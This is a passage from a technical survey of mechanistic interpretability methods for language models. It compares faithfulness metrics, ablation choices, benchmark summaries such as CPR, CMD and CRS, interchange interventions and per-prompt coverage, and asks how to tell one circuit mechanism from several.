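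In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied garden-path sentences, which first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. In "The guitarist knew the song", the song could be what the guitarist knew, or it could start a clause that continues with "was too long". In "After the politician signed the bill", a comma would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make the bill the subject of the main clause. They looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that most affect the relative probabilities Pythia-70m gives the two continuations.

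Hanna and Mueller's circuit for the type of sentence with the guitarist had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20, while their circuit for the type with the politician had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. The circuits had some help in these tests, because Hanna and Mueller kept every feature in the embeddings and the first layer, whether or not it was in the circuit. They think the 3.48 circuit probably left out many features that favor the garden-path reading. Adding more features moved the score slowly and unevenly toward 1, but getting close took hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and thousands in Gemma-2-2b, where the original circuits scored 0.07 and 0.23.

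Both Pythia scores are compatible with the features affecting the model's behavior. When Hanna and Mueller switched on features that detect subjects and switched off features that detect objects, the model's preference for one reading of the politician sentences reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. They got the same result on a larger set with almost 8,000 sentences of each type. These experiments are evidence that the features influence the model's preference, but they don't show that anyone has found the whole mechanism.

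### Two ways to average

A faithfulness score for a whole set of prompts also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the baseline is zero and there are two prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 50% |

Dividing the average differences gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two ratios gives 50%. The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the model has a strong preference, while the average of ratios counts each prompt equally.

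Counting prompts equally, which seems fairer, gives extreme scores when the model's difference is close to zero. If the model's difference on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. On prompts the model gets wrong, this method gives a circuit a positive score if it is also wrong and a negative score if it is right. If the model's difference is −0.5, a circuit with −2 scores 400% and a circuit with +2 scores −400%.

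The ratio of averages avoids these extremes, but it lets errors cancel. If the model's difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, the score is 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Hanna and Mueller averaged the ratios over only 24 sentences of each type, so a few sentences with small denominators could partly explain the 3.48.

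### What an ablation leaves in place

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much these choices matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six decisions behind any ablation experiment: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, at which tokens to substitute it, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven published studies they compared made all the same choices.

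They then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Its faithfulness fell when they substituted values from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated the other heads at every token instead of following the positions Wang and colleagues had specified. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. The score was higher for prompts that name the subject first, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. Averaging the ratios for individual prompts gave a substantially higher figure than the original method, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

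The baseline can also depend on what replaces the model's activations. Miller and colleagues tested another circuit, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages leaves about 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport leaves 0%, because those activations carry a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when the activations outside it were replaced this way. Miller and colleagues note that its discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

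Miller and colleagues' clearest case uses a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the true algorithm is known. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so a circuit found by zero ablation has to include the connection. Substituting its value from another input changes nothing, so a circuit found that way can leave it out. Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic discovery methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues compared each method with the circuit that matched its own kind of ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

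They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For the indirect-object task, zero ablation requires the circuit to also determine that a name comes next, while averaging over similar prompts gives it that information. Both are reasonable things to study. But this reasoning doesn't justify all of their results, because the scores also change with the number of prompts averaged over. Changing that number doesn't define a different task that anyone wants to study, so the scores are partly a product of the procedure.

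*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reports six checks instead of a single score, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

### Scoring circuits at every size

Any circuit becomes faithful if it grows large enough, since the full model has a faithfulness score of 1 by definition. A score therefore means little without the circuit's size and some comparison with chance. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* that their circuits were 80% more faithful than random circuits containing up to 60% of the model.

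Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made size part of the score in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and grade-school science questions, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each discovery method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. They summarize the curve in two ways:

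- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. A higher CPR is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. A CMD of 0 is best.

The benchmark has two metrics because researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the parts that help a model do a task, and CPR suits them. Others want to find everything that affects the behavior, including parts that work against the right answer. CMD suits them because it treats a circuit that outperforms the model as just as wrong as one that underperforms it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CMD for explaining a model's full algorithm.

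Neither summary has fixed best and worst values for real networks, so the random circuits serve as a reference. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they had a CMD of about 0.75, the same as a curve that stays at zero until the circuit contains half the edges and then rises linearly to 1. The attribution method that averages slopes had a CMD of 0.03 on the same test. It did about as well on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, but its CMD rose to 0.22 on the harder science questions in that model, the most realistic test in the set.

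Exact patching sometimes did worse than its approximation. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the averaged slopes (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues ran the slow exact method on fewer examples, which may explain some of the gap. They also point out that the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

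The benchmark does not cover in-context learning. Mueller and colleagues gave the models no worked examples because it is hard to separate the learning from the task the examples demonstrate. The benchmark's scores are therefore evidence about methods for finding circuits, and only indirect evidence about in-context learning, which induction heads and function-vector heads are supposed to explain.

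### Overshoot and late recovery

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (October 2026) criticized both summaries in *Slaying the Hydra*, first for how they handle overshoot, where a circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model. Overshoot raises CPR, so a method can score higher by leaving out components that reduce the logit difference. It worsens CMD, which counts it like any other deviation from 1.

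*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD from the other side, objecting that a method that correctly finds components with strong negative effects will include them, which lowers faithfulness and makes CMD worse. This objection is only partly convincing, because a circuit that contained the positive and negative components in the balance the model uses would have a faithfulness close to 1. CMD therefore mostly penalizes adding negative components well before the positive ones that offset them.

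The other complaint from Vaidyanathan and colleagues is that both summaries measure size on a linear scale. The range from 1% to 2% of the network counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where almost any method has already recovered the behavior. They propose a circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages faithfulness over sizes on a logarithmic scale and counts any value above 1 as 1. The difference is easiest to see in the weight that each approach gives to the benchmark's ten sizes:

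| Share of the network in the circuit | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight in CRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes) | 3% | 50% |
| 5% and 10% | 12% | 20% |
| 20% and 50% | 60% | 21% |
| 100% | 25% | 9% |

Researchers usually want small circuits. Hanna and colleagues, for example, aimed for 1–2% of the model's edges. Circuits of that size hardly affect CPR or CMD, and a quarter of the weight in each score goes to the complete model, whose faithfulness is always 1.

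The choice of metric can change which ranking of components scores better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two rankings for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. Circuits built from the first recovered the behavior from the smallest sizes onward. Circuits built from the second recovered nothing until they contained about 1% of the network, and then overshot. The second ranking had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first had the better CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

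Vaidyanathan and colleagues were also promoting their own discovery method, so their choice of summary deserves some suspicion. But the new score does not simply favor that method. Across 12 combinations of model and task from the benchmark, their method's average CMD was about 0.24, while a rival method's was about 0.92 because its circuits overshot by so much. The rival still had a higher CPR and a higher CRS for faithfulness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting several summaries, along with measures of the effect of ablating the circuit itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), however, compared methods on the benchmark by CMD alone.

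Capping faithfulness at 1 also means that a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 would count as perfect at its size, even if it left out half of what the model does. The logarithmic scale rests on the assumption that a good explanation is small. If a behavior depends on a third of the network, as a capability as broad as in-context learning might, even an accurate circuit for it will have a low CRS.

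## The share of examples a mechanism handles

A circuit with an average faithfulness of 90% might supply 90% of the logit difference on every prompt, or all of it on nine prompts in ten and none on the tenth. Per-example coverage, the share of inputs on which a mechanism accounts for the model's behavior, distinguishes these cases.

If the circuit supplies 90% on every prompt, the same parts are at work each time, which is good evidence for the unity claim. The remaining 10% could come from undiscovered helper components or from a second mechanism that always contributes a little. The result also gives the boundary claim some support, but researchers would still have to check whether the circuit is active on tasks outside the capability.

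If the circuit fails completely on one prompt in ten and the model still succeeds there, something else must be producing those answers, which casts doubt on the unity claim. The effect on the boundary claim depends on what the prompts the circuit fails on have in common. If they are all very long, for example, one could redefine the capability to exclude long prompts. If they have nothing in common, no sensible redefinition will make the capability match the mechanism.

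A circuit can match a model well on average and still disagree with it on many individual prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested a known circuit of eight attention heads in a four-layer transformer. The model reads a Python function with a half-written description of its arguments and has to predict which argument comes next, from 14 candidates. The circuit's average faithfulness was 1.02, which looks nearly perfect, but it chose the same argument as the model on only 77.1% of the prompts the model got right and 35.8% of those it got wrong. The model was wrong on 3,536 of the 10,000 test prompts, so the two agreed on about 62% overall.

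Averages can also mislead when researchers choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of circuits of equal size in which the one with the better faithfulness score behaved worse on held-out prompts. With zero ablation, the gap in these pairs averaged about 25 percentage points on each of two tasks.

### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention is a more specific test than faithfulness because it checks whether a part of the network holds the quantity that a proposed algorithm assigns to it. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third.

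1. Run the network on a base input, 4 + 2 + 8. The answer is 14, and the location should hold 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 3 + 8 + 7. The answer is 18, and the location should hold 11.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the location with its value from the source run. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm predicts, which is 11 + 8 = 19.

An output of 19 is good evidence for the hypothesis because it is the answer to neither input. An output of 14 would suggest that later layers don't use the location for this task, and an output of 18 would suggest that the location already holds the complete sum. An output of 13 could mean that the location holds only the first number (3 + 2 + 8) or only the third (4 + 2 + 7), so one pair of inputs isn't enough.

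Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. Each swap either succeeds or fails, so an overshoot on one pair can't cancel an undershoot on another, as it can with logit differences. But the score is still an average, and Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of its tests is mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network.

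The location is rarely a single neuron. Pîslar and colleagues used a search procedure that learns a set of directions in a layer's representation and swaps only the part along those directions. Because the procedure chooses directions that make the swaps succeed, high accuracy is partly a result of the search.

### The largest set of inputs that fits

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm holds without exception. They studied networks that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. On a difficult test set, BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time, and an LSTM, an older type of network, was right 46% of the time. They hypothesized that a successful network first works out how matching phrases are related, such as "every baker" in one sentence and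 "no angry baker" in the other, and then combines the results.

They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They linked two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions. Then they searched for the largest clique, a set in which every example is linked to every other. Within a clique, the algorithm predicts every swap correctly. They also required at least one swap in the clique to change the answer, because otherwise a location that has no effect on the answer could pass.

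For almost every type of phrase, the algorithm held on a significant number of examples in BERT and on far fewer in the LSTM. The comparison is meaningful, but it counts only the examples each network got right. Coverage of all inputs would be lower, and it would fall further for the LSTM, which got more of them wrong.

The clique requirement is also very strict. If 100 inputs form 50 couples and a swap fails only between the two members of a couple, then 50 of the 4,950 pairs fail and the accuracy is 99%. But a clique can contain only one member of each couple, so the algorithm covers only 50 of the 100 inputs. Pîslar, Geiger and colleagues later called the clique test too rigid for this reason.

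### Dividing the inputs among several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 correctly on all 1,000 possible inputs. They tested seven hypotheses about what each layer holds: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the complete sum. The numbers were still separate through layer 4, and the network had added all three by layer 11. In between, each partial sum passed some swap tests and failed others. The sum of the first two numbers did better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second.

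The complete sum passed every test at every layer, but this is trivial. It shows only that each layer carries whatever determines the answer, and doesn't identify the steps in between.

Pîslar and colleagues let different algorithms account for different inputs. They choose an accuracy threshold, such as 95%, and run the swaps between all pairs of inputs for each algorithm. They then rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed under that algorithm and add them to a group, starting with the highest, until the next input would bring the group's accuracy below the threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. They assign any inputs that fit no algorithm to the trivial model. The hypothesis's strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, so it is a form of per-example coverage.

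Their second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. The network could work from the inside out, or it could first use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". They took candidate steps from both routes and tested them at layer 10:

| Required accuracy | Best coverage by a single algorithm | Coverage by combinations |
|---|---|---|
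| 100% | about 50% or less | 75% for one, 88% for another |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

For the same layer of the same network, someone who allows one swap in five to fail can report that a single step explains all the inputs, while someone who allows no failures has to report half or less. Results for addition at layer 7 followed the same pattern, with combinations ahead at thresholds from 90% to 100% and no difference at 80%. The pattern reflects a trade-off between faithfulness and coverage. An account that gives every input to the trivial model is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, while one that gives every input to a single algorithm makes a strong claim that may often be wrong.

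A combination of algorithms can't cover fewer examples than its best member, because the procedure starts with the largest group any one algorithm covers and then adds to it. The informative result is the size of the increase, and going from half to 88% is a lot.

The groups also depend on which swaps succeeded, not on any property of the inputs. A boundary claim would need a rule that picks out a group in advance, such as "the first number is 3 or less". A combination of algorithms also doesn't have to mean several mechanisms. If some inputs fit "holds the first number" and others fit "holds the sum of the first two", the network might be doing the same calculation on all of them but be further along on some. Pîslar and colleagues interpret their results in roughly this way, as a network that doesn't move between stages in sharp steps.

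### The worst inputs

Researchers can also estimate coverage by looking for inputs on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits: a version of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the Python circuit, and a circuit that completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

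Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ablated everything outside each circuit by substituting values from another prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. Earlier tests had matched the two prompts closely. In the indirect-object task, for example, the prompts shared a place and an object and differed only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also paired every prompt with every replacement prompt, which gave a million pairs per task.

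| Circuit | Matched prompts: average | Matched prompts: worst | Mixed prompts: average | Mixed prompts: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python arguments | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

A divergence of 8.83 results when the model gives an answer a probability of 1 and the circuit gives it a probability of about 1 in 7,000. In one of the bad cases with matched prompts, the prompt is about Steven giving a kiss to Alicia. The model correctly continues with "Alicia", while the circuit continues with "Steven".

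For the indirect-object circuit, mixing the prompts raised the average divergence almost ninefold. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend mixing, arguing that the proposed algorithm identifies the name without using the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. Mixing is a fair test of the algorithm as people describe it, but it also gives the rest of the network details from an unrelated sentence, and that conflict may cause some of the increase in divergence.

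They noticed that many of the worst indirect-object prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The evidence for romance in particular is weak, since a basketball appears in four of the ten worst mixed cases. The data included only eight objects, so others might be worse.

On the ten worst mixed pairs for the greater-than circuit, where the divergence was above 5, the circuit's most probable answer always matched the model's. If matching the model's top answer counts as success, the circuit handled all ten.

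Finding rare failures takes many examples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,000 random inputs give a reliable upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence. Hanna and Mueller used 24 test sentences for each type of garden path. With that many, a failure that affects one input in 100 would go unnoticed 79% of the time.

### How much the model's errors count

Most tests of the indirect-object circuit use prompts the model almost always gets right. Zhang and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts and separated out the 884 the model got wrong. Under average ablation, the original 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of the model's errors.

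From these figures one can work out the overall coverage under two ways of weighting the prompts, and compare it with a rule that always picks the right name and so contains no information about the model:

| Agreement with the model | 26-head circuit | Always pick the right name |
|---|---|---|
| On prompts the model gets right | 99.5% | 100% |
| On prompts the model gets wrong | 15.2% | 0% |
| Each prompt counts equally | 98.8% | 99.1% |
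| The two groups count equally | 57% | 50% |

If each prompt counts equally, the uninformative rule does slightly better than the circuit. If the two groups count equally, the circuit does better, but its coverage falls to 57%. Neither weighting is simply correct. Someone who wants to know how the model finds the indirect object has reason to care mostly about its successes. But a mechanism should also account for the model's failures, and the circuit usually gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one.

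Some of the gap may arise because a model's errors often have a small margin between the top two answers, so a slight disturbance can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors only with right answers that had similar margins, several gaps shrank. On one set of science questions, a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of the model's right answers overall, but with only 46.7% of those with similar margins and 54.9% of the errors. The gap for indirect objects remained in every configuration they tested.

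They then searched for the missing parts and found 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position. Adding these to the 26-head circuit raised its agreement with the model on errors from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached 17% to 41%. When they replaced the object's contribution to the added heads with that of the word "snack", the enlarged circuit went back to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. So the object affects which name the model chooses, as the examples with kisses and necklaces had suggested, and the original circuit omits that influence.

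### Circuits for single prompts

Another approach is to look for a separate circuit for each prompt. Wu and Barez (2026) did this in *Query Circuits* for the indirect-object task, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and ARC (a set of science questions).

Single prompts bring back the problem of small denominators. They scored multiple-choice questions by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04, and −0.16 when the question was corrupted. A circuit scored 0.10. The usual ratio was 2.15, largely because its denominator was only 0.12. Wu and Barez's alternative is:

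1 − |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(M′)|

Here m(M) and m(C) are the scores of the model and the circuit on the original prompt, and m(M′) is the model's score on the corrupted one. Any result below 0 counts as 0. This circuit gets 0 because its score is further from m(M) than m(M′) is.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) objects more generally that single-prompt scores vary erratically, and recommends measuring faithfulness over many inputs instead. That makes the score steadier but brings back the problem that an average hides differences between inputs.

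Methods designed for whole tasks also find poor circuits for single prompts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges built from one prompt recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one built from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its overall performance. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the estimates of each edge's importance, and averaging over many prompts reduces that noise.

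To fix this, they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of a question, built a circuit from each version, and kept the one that scored best on the original. On MMLU, circuits chosen this way reached an average score of about 0.6 with 1.3% of the model's edges, while circuits built only from the original question needed 51.7% of the edges to do as well. The average doesn't show whether the circuits partly explain most questions or fully explain some of them.

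Keeping the best of ten circuits also favors lucky ones, because the selection uses the same question as the score. Wu and Barez reply that, for one indirect-object prompt, 66 edges appeared in every circuit they compared, including one built from 1,000 prompts. Each circuit had 500 edges, though, so the shared edges made up only about 13% of each. They also used the circuits to find gender-related features in GPT-2 small on 32 prompts where it strongly favored a stereotyped pronoun. Removing the features found with the best-scoring circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst-scoring ones, which is fairly good evidence that the scores reflect something about the model.

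Circuits for single prompts can show which inputs belong together. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for every indirect-object prompt that GPT-2 small got right. The circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the sentence introduced the giver first or second. A claim about where a mechanism stops applying needs a rule like this. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits with different edges can do the same computation. Showing that there are two mechanisms therefore takes further tests, such as running one group's circuit on the other group's prompts.

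### A quarter of the prompts

The best-known figure for coverage in a commercial model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", but said this was hard to quantify precisely.

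This share differs in kind from the others because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether an insight was satisfying. They describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes, and say that even in those, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is therefore more like the method's success rate on prompts that interested its inventors than evidence that they can explain a quarter of what the model does. A different set of prompts could easily have given a different rate.

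Failing to explain a model's behavior on a prompt doesn't show that a mechanism is absent there. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. They saw features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their transcoder had no features for the words it planned in the other poems. Only the first possibility would limit the share of poems in which the model plans.

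Counting prompts also works less well when several mechanisms operate on the same prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" partly by first identifying Texas and partly through a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt. Assigning each prompt to a single mechanism, as Pîslar and colleagues do with their inputs, would leave out one of the two routes in the Dallas example.

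## Telling one mechanism from several

A circuit that works on every prompt is not enough to establish the unity claim, because the model need not use the whole circuit each time. A circuit is a list of components and connections, and it could contain one mechanism for half of the prompts and another for the rest.

### A faithful circuit with two mechanisms in it

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) produced circuits of this kind on purpose in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. One task was arithmetic, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes prompts like "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. For each task, they estimated every edge's effect on the answer, averaged the estimates over 600 prompts, and kept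 the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They then did the same with a dataset containing equal numbers of prompts from both tasks.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The evidence that the model solves the two tasks in different ways is that each task's circuit fails on the other task. The circuit from the mixture works on both, and you couldn't tell from its scores that it came from two tasks. Its score of 0.70 on entity binding isn't clearly better than 0.60, because sampling noise on this task was 9 to 13 points in this model.

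Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score. The arithmetic circuit probably contained many edges it didn't need, so a circuit of the same size could also hold a second mechanism.

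Rai and colleagues saw the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with this method, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. Two of nine pairs didn't show the pattern when they used a cruder estimate of the edges' effects. In one of those, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly captured one mechanism and missed the other. Discovery methods can therefore merge two mechanisms without any sign in the faithfulness score, but they don't always. They could also miss a mechanism that only a few prompts need, because its edges would have low average scores.

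### Running one variant's circuit on another

The mixtures were artificial, and most researchers build a dataset for a single task. To test whether one task can also involve several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues used transfer tests, which check whether a circuit found on one set of inputs also works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The indirect-object sentences, for example, had two or three names, were active or passive, and used real names or labels like "Person X". The entity-binding prompts varied in the number of boxes and the box asked about. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, so they could attribute any failure to transfer to that difference.

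For two variants i and j, the shortfall of i's circuit on j's prompts is:

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the circuits found on variants i and j, and Dⱼ is a set of 200 new prompts from variant j. The formula compares Cᵢ with Cⱼ on the same prompts, so a variant on which every circuit does badly doesn't count as a transfer failure.

With only 200 prompts, two circuits could also differ by chance. To estimate how much, the study drew two resamples of the test prompts, scored a variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the gap between the scores, repeating this 2,000 times. The variant's noise floor is the gap that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. The median noise floor was 5.6 points. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise floors of both variants.

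| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, many of which reuse the same variants, so the totals mostly describe that one task. Across the other three tasks, 15 pairs transferred in both directions, 16 in one direction and 4 in neither.

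One-way transfer was the most common result and is the hardest to interpret. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three names scored 0.98 on sentences with two, better than the two-name circuit's 0.90. On sentences with three names, the three-name circuit also scored 0.98, but the two-name circuit scored only 0.57. The mechanism for three names may include the mechanism for two and add some steps, or the model may use two distinct mechanisms that share enough parts for one circuit to work on both kinds of sentence. Transfer scores can't distinguish these explanations. Counting edges can't either, because every circuit is the same size, so none can contain another.

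The counts also don't distinguish large failures from small ones. Two arithmetic pairs count as one-way, but no arithmetic circuit fell more than about three points short of the variant's own circuit. A circuit can also fail the test only by scoring too low, not by scoring too high. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for prompts with eight boxes passed on prompts with two even though it scored 1.98, about twice the model's own effect.

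The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them compare names with labels like "Person X", and these failed in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the label circuit. The label circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Another three pairs involve questions about the last of eight boxes. Not all of the seven are clear, since one of the failures was a shortfall of 5.9 points against a noise floor of 5.3.

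These tests depend on someone guessing which variants to compare. Rai and colleagues also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering prompts by which edges mattered on each and then looking for a circuit in each cluster. For the seven pairs, the clusters largely separated the two variants. The circuits found in the clusters worked on clearly different variants in four of the seven cases and on somewhat different ones in a fifth, while random groups of prompts showed such a division in two cases. On the remaining pairs, clustering did not consistently do better than random grouping. Clustering seems to pick up the plainest differences but not subtler ones.

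### Different circuits for the same computation

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two circuits with different edges are two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It then has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. The rule for solving the task is the same in every condition.

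The study used five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A pruning method started with each full network and removed an edge whenever doing so changed the output by less than a set threshold. Running it on three separate samples of prompts for each model and each of the five conditions gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialized, but in the largest model most of the difference between circuits for different bands came from rerunning the procedure on new prompts. Overlap is usually measured by the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in either. In that model it averaged 0.366 for circuits from different bands and only 0.385 for two circuits from the same band. The signs of specialization were that, in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, on average only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in the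 circuits for all five conditions, and that in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were consistently larger than those for common words.

To find out what the differing edges do, Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions. They then added the edges found only in one band's circuit and measured accuracy on each band. In the largest model, accuracy rose 75.6 points on the band the edges came from and 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random edges added about 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Edges labeled as specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones.

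The universal core alone reached 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. Adding every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The band-specific edges had no accuracy on their own and added almost nothing to this larger shared core. They seem to be interchangeable with other edges that would work equally well.

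Makou and colleagues also tested whether the computation is shared by replacing the model's representation at the last token with its representation from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. This test is probably the strongest evidence that the computation is shared, because it doesn't rely on the discovered circuits.

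Their explanation is that the network can carry the same signal along several routes. A pruning method can remove any one of them without much damage, but then it has to keep the others. Small differences between prompts can decide which routes remain. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", also found circuits with different edges that worked across bands.

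The equivalence has limits, though. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of the prompts with common words right, but circuits for common words got only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words right. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on subject-verb agreement. Such a gap would probably count as one-way transfer by Rai and colleagues' standard, which is a reason for caution in treating their 86 one-way pairs as evidence of different mechanisms.

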